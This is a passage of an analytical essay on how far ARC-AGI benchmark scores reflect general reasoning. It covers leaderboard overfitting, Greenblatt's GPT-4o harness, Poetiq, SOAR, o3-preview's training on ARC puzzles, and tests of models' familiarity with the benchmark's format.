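or four points. Now suppose 100 equally good programs enter, each with its own independent luck. The luckiest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the best program will score around 30%. It is no better than the others, and on new tasks it would probably fall back to 20%.

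| Equally good, independent entries | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 13 points |
| 10,000 | 15 points |

Blum and Hardt show that for entries fixed in advance, the error grows slowly, roughly with √(log k / n), where k is the number of entries and n the number of test examples. When each entry can build on earlier scores, as in the majority-vote attack, the error can grow much faster, with √(k / n). For 10,000 scores on 100 tasks, the second formula gives a number larger than any possible error, so it sets no useful limit in the worst case.

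Scores of real ARC entries are inflated less than the table suggests, because the entries aren't independent. They face the same tasks, and many use similar methods or borrow each other's code. If the private set happens to contain many falling puzzles, every program with a falling operation benefits, and picking the best of them doesn't add to that shared luck. It adds only the luck that differs between entries. If three quarters of the variance in scores is common to all entries, the part that differs has a standard error of two points instead of four, and the best of 100 is about five points too high instead of ten.

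Entries also differ in real ability, and a program that is far better than the rest will probably win without much luck. In 2020, though, the top two entries were only two points apart, which is half a standard error.

### What the pooled 2020 entries could solve

Chollet and colleagues also found that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, although the best single entry solved only about a fifth. In their paper on ARC-AGI-2, they note that the successful entries mostly used variations of brute-force program search. They concluded that nearly half the private tasks might be solvable using computing power and little of the abstract reasoning ARC was meant to test.

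If twenty programs each had an independent 20% chance of solving each task, together they would solve about 99 of the 100. The 914 teams together solved only 49%, so their entries overlapped heavily in what they could and couldn't solve. This overlap is another reason to reduce the figures in the table.

The 49% figure counts a task as solved if any entry in the pool got it right, including by luck. A single program has to decide which few answers to submit, so 49% should not be read as the score that a bigger search would have reached in 2020. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) overlooks this difference when it notes that the top three scores of 2024 averaged 44.5% and suggests that progress had not exceeded what systems could do collectively five years earlier. The 2024 programs had to choose their answers without knowing which were right.

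The term "brute force" also obscures how much the solvers relied on their designers' knowledge. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* states that with unlimited computing power, one could solve ARC-AGI by exhaustively searching a domain-specific language, and that this wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre. That is true only if the language can express the solutions. So the half of the private set that can be brute-forced consists of tasks for which somebody had written suitable operations.

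The organizers also noted that there was no proper human baseline, since only two people had tested the private tasks, scoring 97% and 98%, and that the task sets seemed to vary in difficulty. When ARC Prize ran Wind's program again in 2024, it got 39% on the public evaluation tasks but 17% on the new semi-private ones. *MADIL* credits the program with only 117 of the 400 public tasks, or 29%, which is still well above 17%. ARC Prize lists overfitting to public examples, small samples and easier public tasks as possible causes of the gap.

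### Evidence from other contests

Heavy reuse of test data has distorted leaderboard scores in other fields surprisingly little. Kaggle normally divides a contest's hidden test data into two parts. Entrants see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and the other part decides the winners. If entrants have adapted to the visible scores, their programs should do worse on the second part.

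*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) made this comparison for 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on 34 contests that scored entries by the share of correct answers. In most of these, the average difference between the two parts was under two percentage points, and each part had the higher scores about equally often. Roelofs and colleagues then took the four contests with the most submissions and examined the top tenth of entries, which should have adapted most. The effect was still at most about one percentage point, even though one of these contests had more than 35,000 submissions.

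Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, called the Ladder, that shows a new score only if it clearly beats the entrant's previous best, and otherwise repeats the old one. Entrants then can't build on small lucky gains, and the worst-case error grows much more slowly with the number of submissions than on an ordinary leaderboard. Developers who use an ordinary leaderboard only to check for large improvements are in effect following the same rule. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the rankings hardly changed.

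These results are a good reason not to assume that 10,000 reported scores ruined ARC's private set, but they come mostly from much larger test sets. Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps than the rest. In one, the organizers had not divided the data at random. The other four had very small test sets in one way or another: 90 examples in the visible part, 100 or 209 in the final part, or about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting, while ARC's private set had 100 tasks.

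The inflation shrinks as the number of hidden tasks grows. With 10,000 tasks instead of 100, the standard error in the earlier example falls from 4 points to 0.4, and the best of 100 equally good entries scores one point too high instead of ten. The Ladder doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that lets entrants overfit it severely when the sample is small.

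Still, the small Kaggle contests don't prove that reuse inflated scores on ARC. Roelofs and colleagues do not count them as examples of adaptation, because small sets also produce large gaps between visible and final scores by chance. In the two contests with small final sets, the gap narrowed among the very best submissions, where adaptation should have widened it. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of Kaggle, presents contests with large gaps, including the M5 forecasting contest. But it selected some of the largest, so its examples are weak evidence of how common such gaps are.

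Reuse may also distort the ranking of programs less than their scores. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors' surprise that, after years of work on one popular test set, image-recognition models ranked in almost the same order on new images. An accurate ranking is enough to award a prize, but measuring how much of ARC a program can really solve also requires accurate scores.

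### A check on fresh ARC-AGI-1 tasks

The semi-private set that ARC Prize added in 2024 allows a rough check. Its 100 tasks had not been used in the earlier contests, so a program whose private score came largely from reuse should have done worse on them. Wind's program scored 21% on the private set and 17% on the semi-private one. The ARChitects, who won the 2024 contest, scored 53.5% on the private set and 56.0% on the semi-private one.

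The winner of the last contest, which had the most accumulated feedback to draw on, therefore did slightly better on the fresh tasks. If reuse had added ten points to its score, we would expect a clear drop. But chance alone produces differences of about seven points between two such sets at this score level, so the comparison can't rule out an inflation of a few points. The comparison also depends on the two sets being about equally hard and on ARC Prize having run the same version of the program on both.

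### Separate feedback and final scores in 2025

For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers stopped using one set of tasks for both the live leaderboard and the final scores. Under the 2025 rules that Chollet and colleagues published, the leaderboard showed scores on the 120 semi-private tasks, and the organizers revealed scores on the 120 private tasks only once, after the contest had closed. Teams also had to publish their code before learning their final scores. Each submission still ran on all 240 tasks during the contest, so a team knew its program would finish in time, as the entrant Guillermo Barbadillo (ironbar) explains in his working notes, *Iteration 3. Ideal test-time training setup*.

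A team could still adapt to the semi-private tasks, but that would no longer help it win. The final scores also give a second measurement of the same teams. The leaderboard figures for the first two teams in the table come from NVIDIA, whose researchers entered as NVARC, and from the ARChitects (2025). The figures for the other two teams come from an undated leaderboard that Chollet and colleagues published during the contest, so those teams may have improved afterwards.

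| Team | Leaderboard score | Final private score | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 |

All four teams' scores dropped, and their ranking stayed the same. No single drop is remarkable, because chance differences between two sets of 120 tasks are typically between five and six points for a program at NVARC's level. Four drops out of four look more suspicious, but the teams all faced the same two sets, so all four scores would have dropped if the private tasks happened to be slightly harder for computers. The organizers had matched the sets by human accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that they are equally hard for programs.

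The drops matter for comparing later results. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small language model with a semi-private score of 27%, which should be compared with NVARC's leaderboard score of 27.64%, not its final score of 24.03%. Similarly, Case and Danger's combination of AlexNot with NVARC has a leaderboard score of 31.53%, which is 3.9 points above NVARC's leaderboard score but 7.5 points above its final score.

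The ARChitects' account shows how one team's scores changed from set to set. Before submitting, the team estimated its score from the public evaluation tasks, which it had not used to train that version. The system solved about 30.5% of these when given the correct output grid size, and a second model predicted the size correctly about 85% of the time. Multiplying the two gave an expected score of 26%. The system scored 21.67% on the leaderboard, and the team suspected that it had overfitted to the evaluation set. The final score was 16.53%.

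The team could test ideas on the public tasks as often as it liked. It made 60 submissions to the leaderboard, 17 of them with the type of model it finally used, and got no feedback from the private tasks until the end. The less the team could adapt to a set, the lower it scored. Picking the best of even 17 submissions can inflate a score. If the 17 had been equally good and independent, the best would have scored about six points too high. They were neither equally good nor independent, and chance could explain each drop between sets, but the final score was more than a third below the team's own forecast.

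## Search programs written around a language model: GPT-4o in 2024 and Gemini 3 Pro in 2025

Wind's solver could only combine operations that he had written. By 2024, large language models could write ordinary Python, which can express the rule of any ARC task, so a designer no longer had to guess which operations the hidden tasks would need. But the models did badly when people simply asked them for the answer. In ARC Prize's test of this approach, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9% of the public evaluation tasks and 5% of the semi-private ones.

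In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, got GPT-4o to solve 50% of a sample of the public evaluation tasks. He explains in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that the model wrote about 8,000 Python programs for each task, and his own software picked out those that worked on the examples. The project took him six days and about $40,000 in model fees. Readers soon began arguing over whether GPT-4o or Greenblatt had solved the puzzles.

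### Turning grids into text

Greenblatt showed GPT-4o an image of each grid, but the model often got colours and shapes wrong, and on grids larger than 12 by 12 it could not read the colours of the cells. So he also wrote code that described the grids in text, in most detail when the input and output were the same size. For a made-up task in which a blue bar falls to the floor, GPT-4o would have received roughly the following text (0 is black, 1 is blue, letters are columns and numbers are rows):

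```
              input      output
grid          0|1|1      0|0|0
              0|0|0      0|0|0
              0|0|0      0|1|1
blue cells    B1 C1      B3 C3
shape         A1 B1      A1 B1
changes       blue to black: B1 C1
              black to blue: B3 C3
```

The "blue cells" line gives the position of each connected shape. The "shape" line describes each one as if it were moved to the top left corner, so two copies of a shape have the same description wherever they are. The last lines list the cells that changed.

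A person would see at a glance that the bar has dropped. For GPT-4o, Greenblatt's code finds the bar and describes it in text. The description shows that each grid contains one blue shape, that the two shapes are identical, and that the row number has gone from 1 to 3. GPT-4o still has to produce the rule.

### Prompts and worked examples

Each request to GPT-4o began with several solved puzzles. For each one, Greenblatt had written by hand an explanation of how to work out the rule and express it in code, along with the code itself. With the new task and the images included, a request came to about 30,000 tokens (word fragments or their image equivalent). He wrote separate sets of examples for tasks that change the grid's size and tasks that do not.

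Greenblatt then tested which examples to include and which to put first or last. He did most of this testing on training tasks and a little on 100 of the public evaluation tasks, and the results he reported came from other tasks. GPT-4o often did not follow the reasoning shown in the examples and wrote much shorter answers than he had asked for, so he doubted that all his work on the examples had been worthwhile.

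### Checking and repairing the programs

GPT-4o first wrote about 5,000 programs per task, and Greenblatt's software ran each of them on the example inputs. If fewer than 32 programs got every example right, the software chose 12 of the failed programs, mainly those whose outputs were closest to the correct ones. The software then gave GPT-4o each program's output and showed where it differed from the correct grid, and GPT-4o tried to fix the code. It made about 3,000 attempts per task, with the most attempts on the most promising programs. Greenblatt had written worked examples for this step too, some based on repairs that an earlier version had failed to make.

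Finally, the software took the programs that fitted all the examples, ran them on the test input, and submitted the three most common answers. It never submitted an unchanged copy of the test input, because Greenblatt knew that no ARC task has that answer. This benchmark-specific rule would have made the system fail the ConceptARC test in which copying the input is correct.

### What each part contributed

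Greenblatt measured several versions on 100 public evaluation tasks.

| Version | Programs per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with a simple text grid | 1,024 | 25% |
| Separate prompts by grid size, with positions and shapes | 1,024 | 27% |
| List of changes added | 1,024 | 30% |
| The same, with more programs | 2,048 | 34% |
| Programs from all prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
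| Repair step added | about 8,200 | 50% |

Differences of two or three points could be luck with so few tasks. The repair step helped the most, and it helped more than Greenblatt expected. It fixed about a fifth of the tasks the system would otherwise have failed.

He also estimated how much more sampling he would have needed without his improvements. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points. Reaching 37% would have taken about 43,000 programs per task with the first prompt, and he expected it to take about 4,100 with the best one. Reaching 50% without repairs would have taken 1.5 million programs with the first prompt and 100,000 with the best. By this estimate, the better prompts and the repair step together reduced the sampling needed by more than 99%. The larger figures assume the trend continues far beyond the range he measured.

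In the first row, the system solved 25% of the tasks without the detailed descriptions of shapes and changes, well above the 9% that GPT-4o managed when ARC Prize asked it directly for a grid. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since ARC Prize allowed that baseline one attempt per task. More importantly, the first version already included hand-written worked examples. Greenblatt had no figures for a version with a similar number of programs but no step-by-step reasoning, so his results don't show how much of the 25% depended on that reasoning.

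### Scores on unpublished tasks

ARC Prize later verified a smaller version of Greenblatt's system, in which GPT-4o wrote 2,048 programs per task. It scored 42% on the public evaluation set and 43% on the semi-private set, whereas Wind's program had dropped from 39% to 17%. In their report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten points between these sets as a sign of overfitting. Greenblatt's system passed this test.

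The result makes it less likely that GPT-4o was remembering answers or that Greenblatt had fitted his prompts to the public puzzles. Either should have made the semi-private score lower than the public one. Memorization was a concern because leading language models had trained on material from GitHub, a code-sharing site that hosts the public tasks, their answers and programs from earlier contests. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about five points, so the comparison would not detect a small effect. The semi-private tasks are also still ARC tasks, with the same sort of grids and objects, so they could not show whether the design would help with anything else.

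Greenblatt first announced a new record, because the best earlier program had scored 34% on the private set. Commenters pointed out that the same program had scored 52% on the public tasks, slightly more than his own. He said he wouldn't have claimed the record if he had known this, and corrected the post.

### Greenblatt or GPT-4o?

One reader of Redwood Research's blog found it odd to credit GPT-4o "instead of your own cleverness in reshaping the problem to be easier", and considered the model one important component of a larger system Greenblatt had built. Another objected that he was helping the model by giving it different prompts for different kinds of task. On the forum LessWrong, where Greenblatt also published the post, one commenter called the system a joint effort of human and AI, and argued that the human part would not carry over to new types of problem. Another wrote that a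 person familiar with ARC had devised a method that "offloads some of the workload to GPT-4o".

Greenblatt replied that he and GPT-4o both deserved credit. The system would have done much worse without his optimization, and would not have worked at all without GPT-4o or a similar model. He spent much of his time on the prompts and the text descriptions, which he thought of as teaching the model and helping it see. He compared this to education. A child who grew up alone in the woods would be bad at programming, so society deserves some credit for any programmer's skill, but nobody would say the programmer isn't doing the work.

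He also made a less flattering comparison. One can build a system around people that removes most of the interesting thinking from their jobs, and he believed his own system was somewhat like this.

The comparison with sight fits the text descriptions quite well, because ARC allows solvers to start with knowledge of objects, and GPT-4o's trouble with images had little to do with its ability to find rules. The comparison with teaching is weaker. As the first critic pointed out, GPT-4o doesn't retain the lesson after each request, so the lesson stays in Greenblatt's software, which has to add it to every prompt.

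Both contributions were necessary, but almost all the content of a successful program must have been in GPT-4o's proposals before the software checked them. Choosing one program out of 8,000 takes at most 13 bits of information, compared with the 21 bits that Wind's search needed to pick a chain of three operations. Greenblatt likewise notes that sampling random Python programs would not have worked.

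GPT-4o's proposals drew on its training, the task's own examples and Greenblatt's prompt. The prompt gave instructions for working through a task and included sample solutions, but these were the same for every task of a given kind, so the prompt could not have included the particular rule of each new puzzle. Wind wrote the code that crops a grid to a shape, whereas GPT-4o had to write such code itself in Greenblatt's system. The critics were right that Greenblatt's design raised the score a great deal, but he supplied less of each solution than Wind had.

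This does not mean the system was intelligent by Chollet's measure, which treats everything GPT-4o had learned about Python and grids before it was given the task as prior knowledge. Neither Greenblatt nor anyone else could say how much of that knowledge came from ARC material. In 2024, it helped about as much on ARC as a good hand-written language. Agnis Liukis, who competed as alijs, scored 40% on the private set that year with a search over hand-written operations.

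Greenblatt and Chollet themselves disagreed mostly about what the result meant for language models. Chollet had argued that such models do not learn anything new when they face a task. Greenblatt answered that one of three claims had to be false:

- Even a moderate ARC score requires some learning during the task.
- Choosing among a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- Language models never learn while they are running.

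He rejected the last one. He thought that GPT-4o learned something from the examples in its prompt, though far less competently than a person would. He acknowledged that this conclusion would not follow if much of the score came from contaminated training data, but he considered that very unlikely.

Chollet regarded the system as program synthesis, a method he had long recommended for ARC. In remarks that a commenter quoted under Greenblatt's post, he said that a language model provides intuition about which programs are plausible, while running the code checks them exactly, which the model can't do. On this reading, the score reflects the combination, and the model alone would not have reached it.

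Greenblatt did not think ARC was a good measure of progress towards powerful AI, because a designer's effort could raise the score a lot without helping on more realistic tasks. One improvement he had not tried was to divide the puzzles into many more categories, each with its own prompts and tools. He expected this to work but thought it "somewhat defeats the point of ARC-AGI".

### Poetiq's harness for Gemini 3 Pro

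By late 2025, language models had become much better at ARC, and the competition had moved on to the harder ARC-AGI-2. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 31% of its tasks at $0.81 per task. The startup Poetiq built a harness that raised this to 54% at about $31 per task. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet and colleagues confirm both figures and report adding a leaderboard category for such systems.

Poetiq's loop resembles Greenblatt's. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) explains that the harness has the model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and has the model fix any errors. It then combines several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable. Poetiq's system repeats the loop, whereas Greenblatt used a single round of repairs because he thought the money was better spent on more samples.

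The cost per task also rose 38-fold, so some of the 23 points might have come from letting Gemini 3 Pro try each task many times and taking a vote, rather than from Poetiq's design. Separating the two effects would require a run of the plain model that also cost $31 per task.

Poetiq reported that the same harness produced a similar improvement in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per task. ARC Prize (2025) had measured that model without the harness at 37.6%, at $2.20 per task. If Claude with the harness came close to Gemini's 54%, as Poetiq's results indicate, it gained about 16 points. The harness was therefore probably not exploiting a quirk of Gemini. But both models were solving ARC puzzles, so the result does not distinguish a harness full of useful knowledge about ARC from one that would help on any programming problem.

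Chollet and colleagues judged that the harnesses they had seen were domain-specific, but expected that more general ones were possible. They named GEPA and DSPy, two tools that automatically improve the instructions given to a model, as ways to build them. Such a tool needs a task with feedback that distinguishes better attempts from worse ones. Every ARC puzzle provides this, because a program's results can be checked against the example outputs. The model must also already know enough about the subject, and Gemini 3 may have known a good deal about ARC.

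When an observer objected that the approach might not transfer to practical work, Poetiq replied that its ARC solver was specialized but that the "meta-system" behind it was meant for general use. ARC scores cannot confirm that claim, which would need evidence from other fields, preferably with a record of how much people had to change for each one. In December 2025, Poetiq announced a score of 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at less than $8 per task. Poetiq had not specially trained the model, but it had adjusted the prompt and the code, so people had kept working on the solver after its first version.

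Models without such harnesses soon caught up. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72 per task, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on the semi-private set.

### SOAR: a model that learns from its own attempts

Other designers left more of the search to the model. Eric Pang's 2025 system has a language model write Python programs and builds a library of reusable pieces, so the model's code takes the place of Wind's hand-written operations. Jeremy Berman's system improves solutions written in plain English instead of code. Neither system changes the model itself, and the person who wrote the loop decides how the system learns from failure.

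SOAR, by Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer (2025), changes the model as well. It searches for programs that solve ARC tasks, then fine-tunes the language model on the record of that search, adjusting the model's weights so that similar attempts become more likely or more successful. SOAR can then search again with the improved model. Chollet and colleagues, who awarded SOAR second prize for papers in 2025, emphasize that it needs neither a hand-made domain-specific language nor a collection of human solutions.

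Training the model on ARC puzzles automates some of the work that Wind did by hand in 2020. The model learns patterns from the puzzles and stores them in its weights, so nobody has to notice that ARC tasks often involve falling objects and write an operation for that.

People still designed much of the system. They decided how the search should produce and revise programs, how to judge them, and which attempts the model should train on. They also chose a model that had already learned to program, largely from code other people had written. The practice puzzles came from ARC and were designed to illustrate the kinds of concepts the hidden tasks would use.

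ARC Prize's account of the results says that SOAR brought open-source performance on ARC-AGI-1 "up to 52%". The technical report says "by up to 52%", which would make 52% the size of the gain, but the first wording is probably what was meant. Either way, the figure reflects preparation for ARC, even though the model did the preparing. Chollet's formula counts what the model learned as prior knowledge, just as it counts Wind's operations.

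## Frontier models that have seen ARC data: o3 in 2024 and Gemini 3 in 2025

SOAR's designers published how they trained their model on ARC puzzles. The companies behind the largest language models disclose much less, so outsiders usually have to guess how much ARC material a model has seen.

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. This version, now known as o3-preview, solved 75.7% of the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% when it could use about 170 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had solved 5% when ARC Prize asked it for the answers directly. OpenAI had also trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles, and it disclosed only some details of that training at the time.

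### The scores and costs of o3-preview

At OpenAI's request, ARC Prize tested o3 in two settings, one with 6 samples per task and the other with 1,024. The scores and token counts below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The costs assume $80 per million tokens, the price ARC Prize adopted when it last revised its estimates.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens | Cost per task |
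|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $27 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $22 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so all these costs are rough. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* gives the original estimate for the six-sample run on the public tasks as $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772, although 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at the current price. The organizers have changed the price twice and probably did not update this entry the second time. Even the cheaper setting cost about five times as much per puzzle as the $5 the organizers paid people to solve one.

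The model scored 7.1 points higher on the public tasks than on the semi-private ones at the first setting, and 4.0 points higher at the second. Both gaps are below the ten points that the organizers treat as a sign of overfitting, and the public tasks are generally easier. With 1,024 samples, the model used about 24 million tokens on a typical public task and 57 million on a semi-private one, possibly because the public tasks were easier for it or more familiar. But a model that had only memorized public answers would have done much worse on the unpublished tasks.

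Chollet called the result a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In his view, earlier language models mostly retrieved and applied small stored procedures, which fails when a task needs a new combination of them. He speculated that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judges which ones look promising. He thought people had still supplied part of this skill, because the system depended on reasoning examples that human experts had produced and labelled. He expected the model to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Willison (2025) quotes his remark that passing ARC-AGI-1 is a sign of "non-zero fluid intelligence" (some ability to solve unfamiliar problems) but gives little information about how intelligent a system is.

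### Why critics called the model tuned

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, which would be 300 of the 400 tasks, but gave no further details. ARC Prize described the model as "tuned" and said it could not tell how much the ARC training had helped because it had not tested a version without it. Critics also called the model "tuned" because of this training. The score was supposed to show how the model handles unfamiliar problems, but the model had practised on problems of this kind.

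One defence is that OpenAI used the training set for its intended purpose. Chollet and colleagues write that the public training tasks should show the format and let test-takers learn the Core Knowledge that the hidden tasks require. Each hidden task has its own rule, so the 300 puzzles could not have contained the answers. The winners of the 2024 contest also trained on ARC puzzles, far more intensively than OpenAI did.

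This answers the charge of cheating well, but permitted training can still raise a score. A person needs only a few of these puzzles to understand the format, while a network that trains on 300 may also learn which kinds of rule are common in ARC, as Wind did when he solved 200 by hand. OpenAI did not say whether it also made altered copies of the puzzles, or how many times the model trained on each one.

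Other systems trained on ARC give some idea of how far such training could go. The ARChitects' small model scored 56.0% on the semi-private set, well below o3-preview, although the contest limited its hardware. ARC Prize also reported that a large ensemble of the contest's low-cost programs could score 81% on the private set. If that figure counts a task as solved when any program solved it, as the 49% for 2020 did, no single entry could have matched it. Still, systems built for ARC could together solve most of the test, so o3-preview's high score alone did not prove that it was a more general solver.

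### The o3 that OpenAI released

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 1.9% and 2.9%. At high effort it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. ARC Prize left that run off the leaderboard, partly because the tasks it answered tended to be the easier ones.

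OpenAI said that it had not directly trained the released model on ARC. The ARC training of o3-preview may not explain all of the 23 points between the released model's 53% and o3-preview's 75.7%, because ARC Prize lists four other differences between the two. The released version was a different model, could process images, had less computing available for each answer, and had been adjusted by OpenAI for chat and other products. Any of these could have lowered the score. Computing alone had made a difference of 12 points between the two settings of o3-preview.

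To isolate the effect of training on the 300 tasks, OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without them, and give both versions the same amount of compute at test time.

The April result shows that a model could solve about half of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks without its developer training it directly on ARC. That was ten times GPT-4o's score and close to the ARChitects' 56.0%. But ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably been exposed to some of the puzzles indirectly, since they are widely available online, so the result doesn't show what a model with no knowledge of ARC would score.

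(ARC Prize's April account has OpenAI training o3-preview on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include public evaluation tasks as well. The December wording is more specific. If the broader reading is right, the public scores in the table are less trustworthy, but the semi-private ones are not affected.)

### Overfitting to a kind of puzzle

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns its training examples in too much detail and does badly on new ones. Hidden tasks are a good way to detect this. The Decoder reports that Poetiq found many language models did significantly worse on semi-private ARC tasks than on public ones, probably because the public ones were in their training data.

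This check would not detect knowledge-dependent overfitting. Reasoning models can handle tasks somewhat different from those they have trained on. Suppose a model has practised on puzzles in which cells fall to the floor, slide to the left wall, or drop until they hit something red. A hidden task in which cells rise until they touch a blue line has a new rule, but it is only slightly different from the rules the model has practised. If its training included enough different puzzles, every hidden task might be this similar to one of them. The organizers would then see no gap between the model's scores on public and hidden tasks.

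Chollet's formula would reflect the difference if anyone could calculate it. In the earlier invented example, solver B started with 20 of the 100 bits needed for the falling-cell task and scored 1.5. If training on thousands of similar puzzles had raised its starting knowledge to 75 bits, it would have had to supply only 5 bits beyond the 20 in the examples. The task would still have counted as solved, but solver B's score would have been 0.05 / (0.75 + 0.2), or about 0.05.

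Chollet and colleagues say that this kind of overfitting can happen only when the public and hidden tasks are too similar. Matching the ARC-AGI-2 sets in difficulty made ordinary overfitting easier to detect, but it did not make the hidden tasks any less similar to those a model has practised on.

### Gemini 3 and the colours

When ARC Prize tests a language model, it sends each grid as rows of digits from 0 to 9. People who view the puzzles on a screen see a fixed colour in place of each digit. ARC Prize's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet when the organizers tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in late 2025, the model's reasoning gave the correct ARC colours for two digits: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

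The model is unlikely to have guessed the colours, because picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten gives a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The colours also don't come from the best-known alternative, the numbering that computer terminals use for text, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. The model must have learned ARC's colour code in training and recognized from the digits that it applied here.

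So Gemini 3 had seen ARC material, though it is less clear what sort. The colour code appears in the programs people use to draw the puzzles, and anyone who writes about an ARC task is likely to name its colours. A model could have learned the colour code from such pages without practising on any puzzles. Chollet and colleagues draw a somewhat stronger conclusion, that the underlying model represents ARC data well enough to make correct inferences from the format alone. That is reasonable for the colours, but they published only this one fragment, and knowing that 3 is green does not help much with finding a puzzle's rule.

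The fragment also does not show how many points the exposure added. ARC Prize believed that it was helping models but was "not precisely sure how much". The organizers also could not tell whether any company had prepared its models for ARC on purpose, because the puzzles are public and a company that trains on a large part of the internet will collect some by accident.

*Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Deep Think scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2. The ordinary Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.49 per task. o3-preview scored about the same with six samples, but cost more than fifty times as much. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle on which Deep Think used 138,000 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Pro used only 96. That is hardly enough to try out different ideas, so Gemini 3 Pro may have found the right approach almost immediately.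 Familiarity with this kind of puzzle could explain that, but so could general ability if the puzzle was easy.

### How a company could cover the space of puzzles

A few hundred public tasks would not cover every kind of rule, but a company can have a model make more. The organizers describe a simple loop in *ARC-AGI-3*:

1. Ask a model to generate new tasks like the existing ones.
2. Have a model solve them.
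3. Check the solutions automatically.
4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to the correct ones, and start again.

The model could, for instance, write a short program that makes coloured cells rise until they hit a blue line. Running the program on random grids produces as many examples as needed, along with the right answers. The model then sees only the examples and tries to work out the rule. If its output grid matches the program's, its reasoning goes into the training data. The improved model can handle harder puzzles, so the next round can include them.

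The organizers estimate that this could scale to millions of tasks. At that density, a model would have little or nothing left to learn when given a hidden task. As with SOAR, people would decide to prepare for ARC and supply a reliable way to check answers, but nobody would have to study the puzzles by hand.

The organizers believe that the leading reasoning models were trained densely on ARC-like tasks, "either incidentally or intentionally". The Decoder goes further and writes that the laboratories are tuning their systems to ARC's specific logic. Neither has evidence from inside a company. Such training is practical, since NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, documented how it produced synthetic puzzles on a large scale.

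### Replacing the digits with symbols

If a model depends on having seen ARC's usual format, changing the format should lower its score. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced each digit with a symbol and left the puzzles and the prompt otherwise unchanged. The middle column below shows the test input of the falling-cell task in their code. The right column shows another possible change, which swaps the digits 1 to 9 with one another.

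```
usual digits     symbols      swapped digits
0 0 4            ! ! #        0 0 2
1 0 0            ? ! !        7 0 0
0 0 0            ! ! !        0 0 0
```

Beger and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version of the public evaluation sets, at medium reasoning effort. A person seeing any of these versions for the first time would have the same puzzle to solve.

| Public evaluation set | Digits | Symbols | Average drop |
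|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% | 14 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% | 8 points |

The drop on ARC-AGI-1 is too large to be chance. The size of the drop on ARC-AGI-2 is less certain, because there are fewer tasks and the two symbol runs already differ by more than three points. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, but conclude that GPT-5.2 has overfitted to the digits through training on ARC tasks, so its usual score overstates how well it handles such problems in general.

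Part of the drop may have nothing to do with ARC. Language models train on many tables of numbers and almost none of exclamation marks and ampersands. They may also split rows of symbols into tokens less neatly, which would make columns harder to track. Running the same substitution on an unrelated task with grids of numbers would show how much these problems lower scores. Swapping the digits with one another would be another useful control, because it keeps the familiar numbers and breaks only ARC's colour code. However, a model that had trained on recoloured copies of the puzzles would pass easily.

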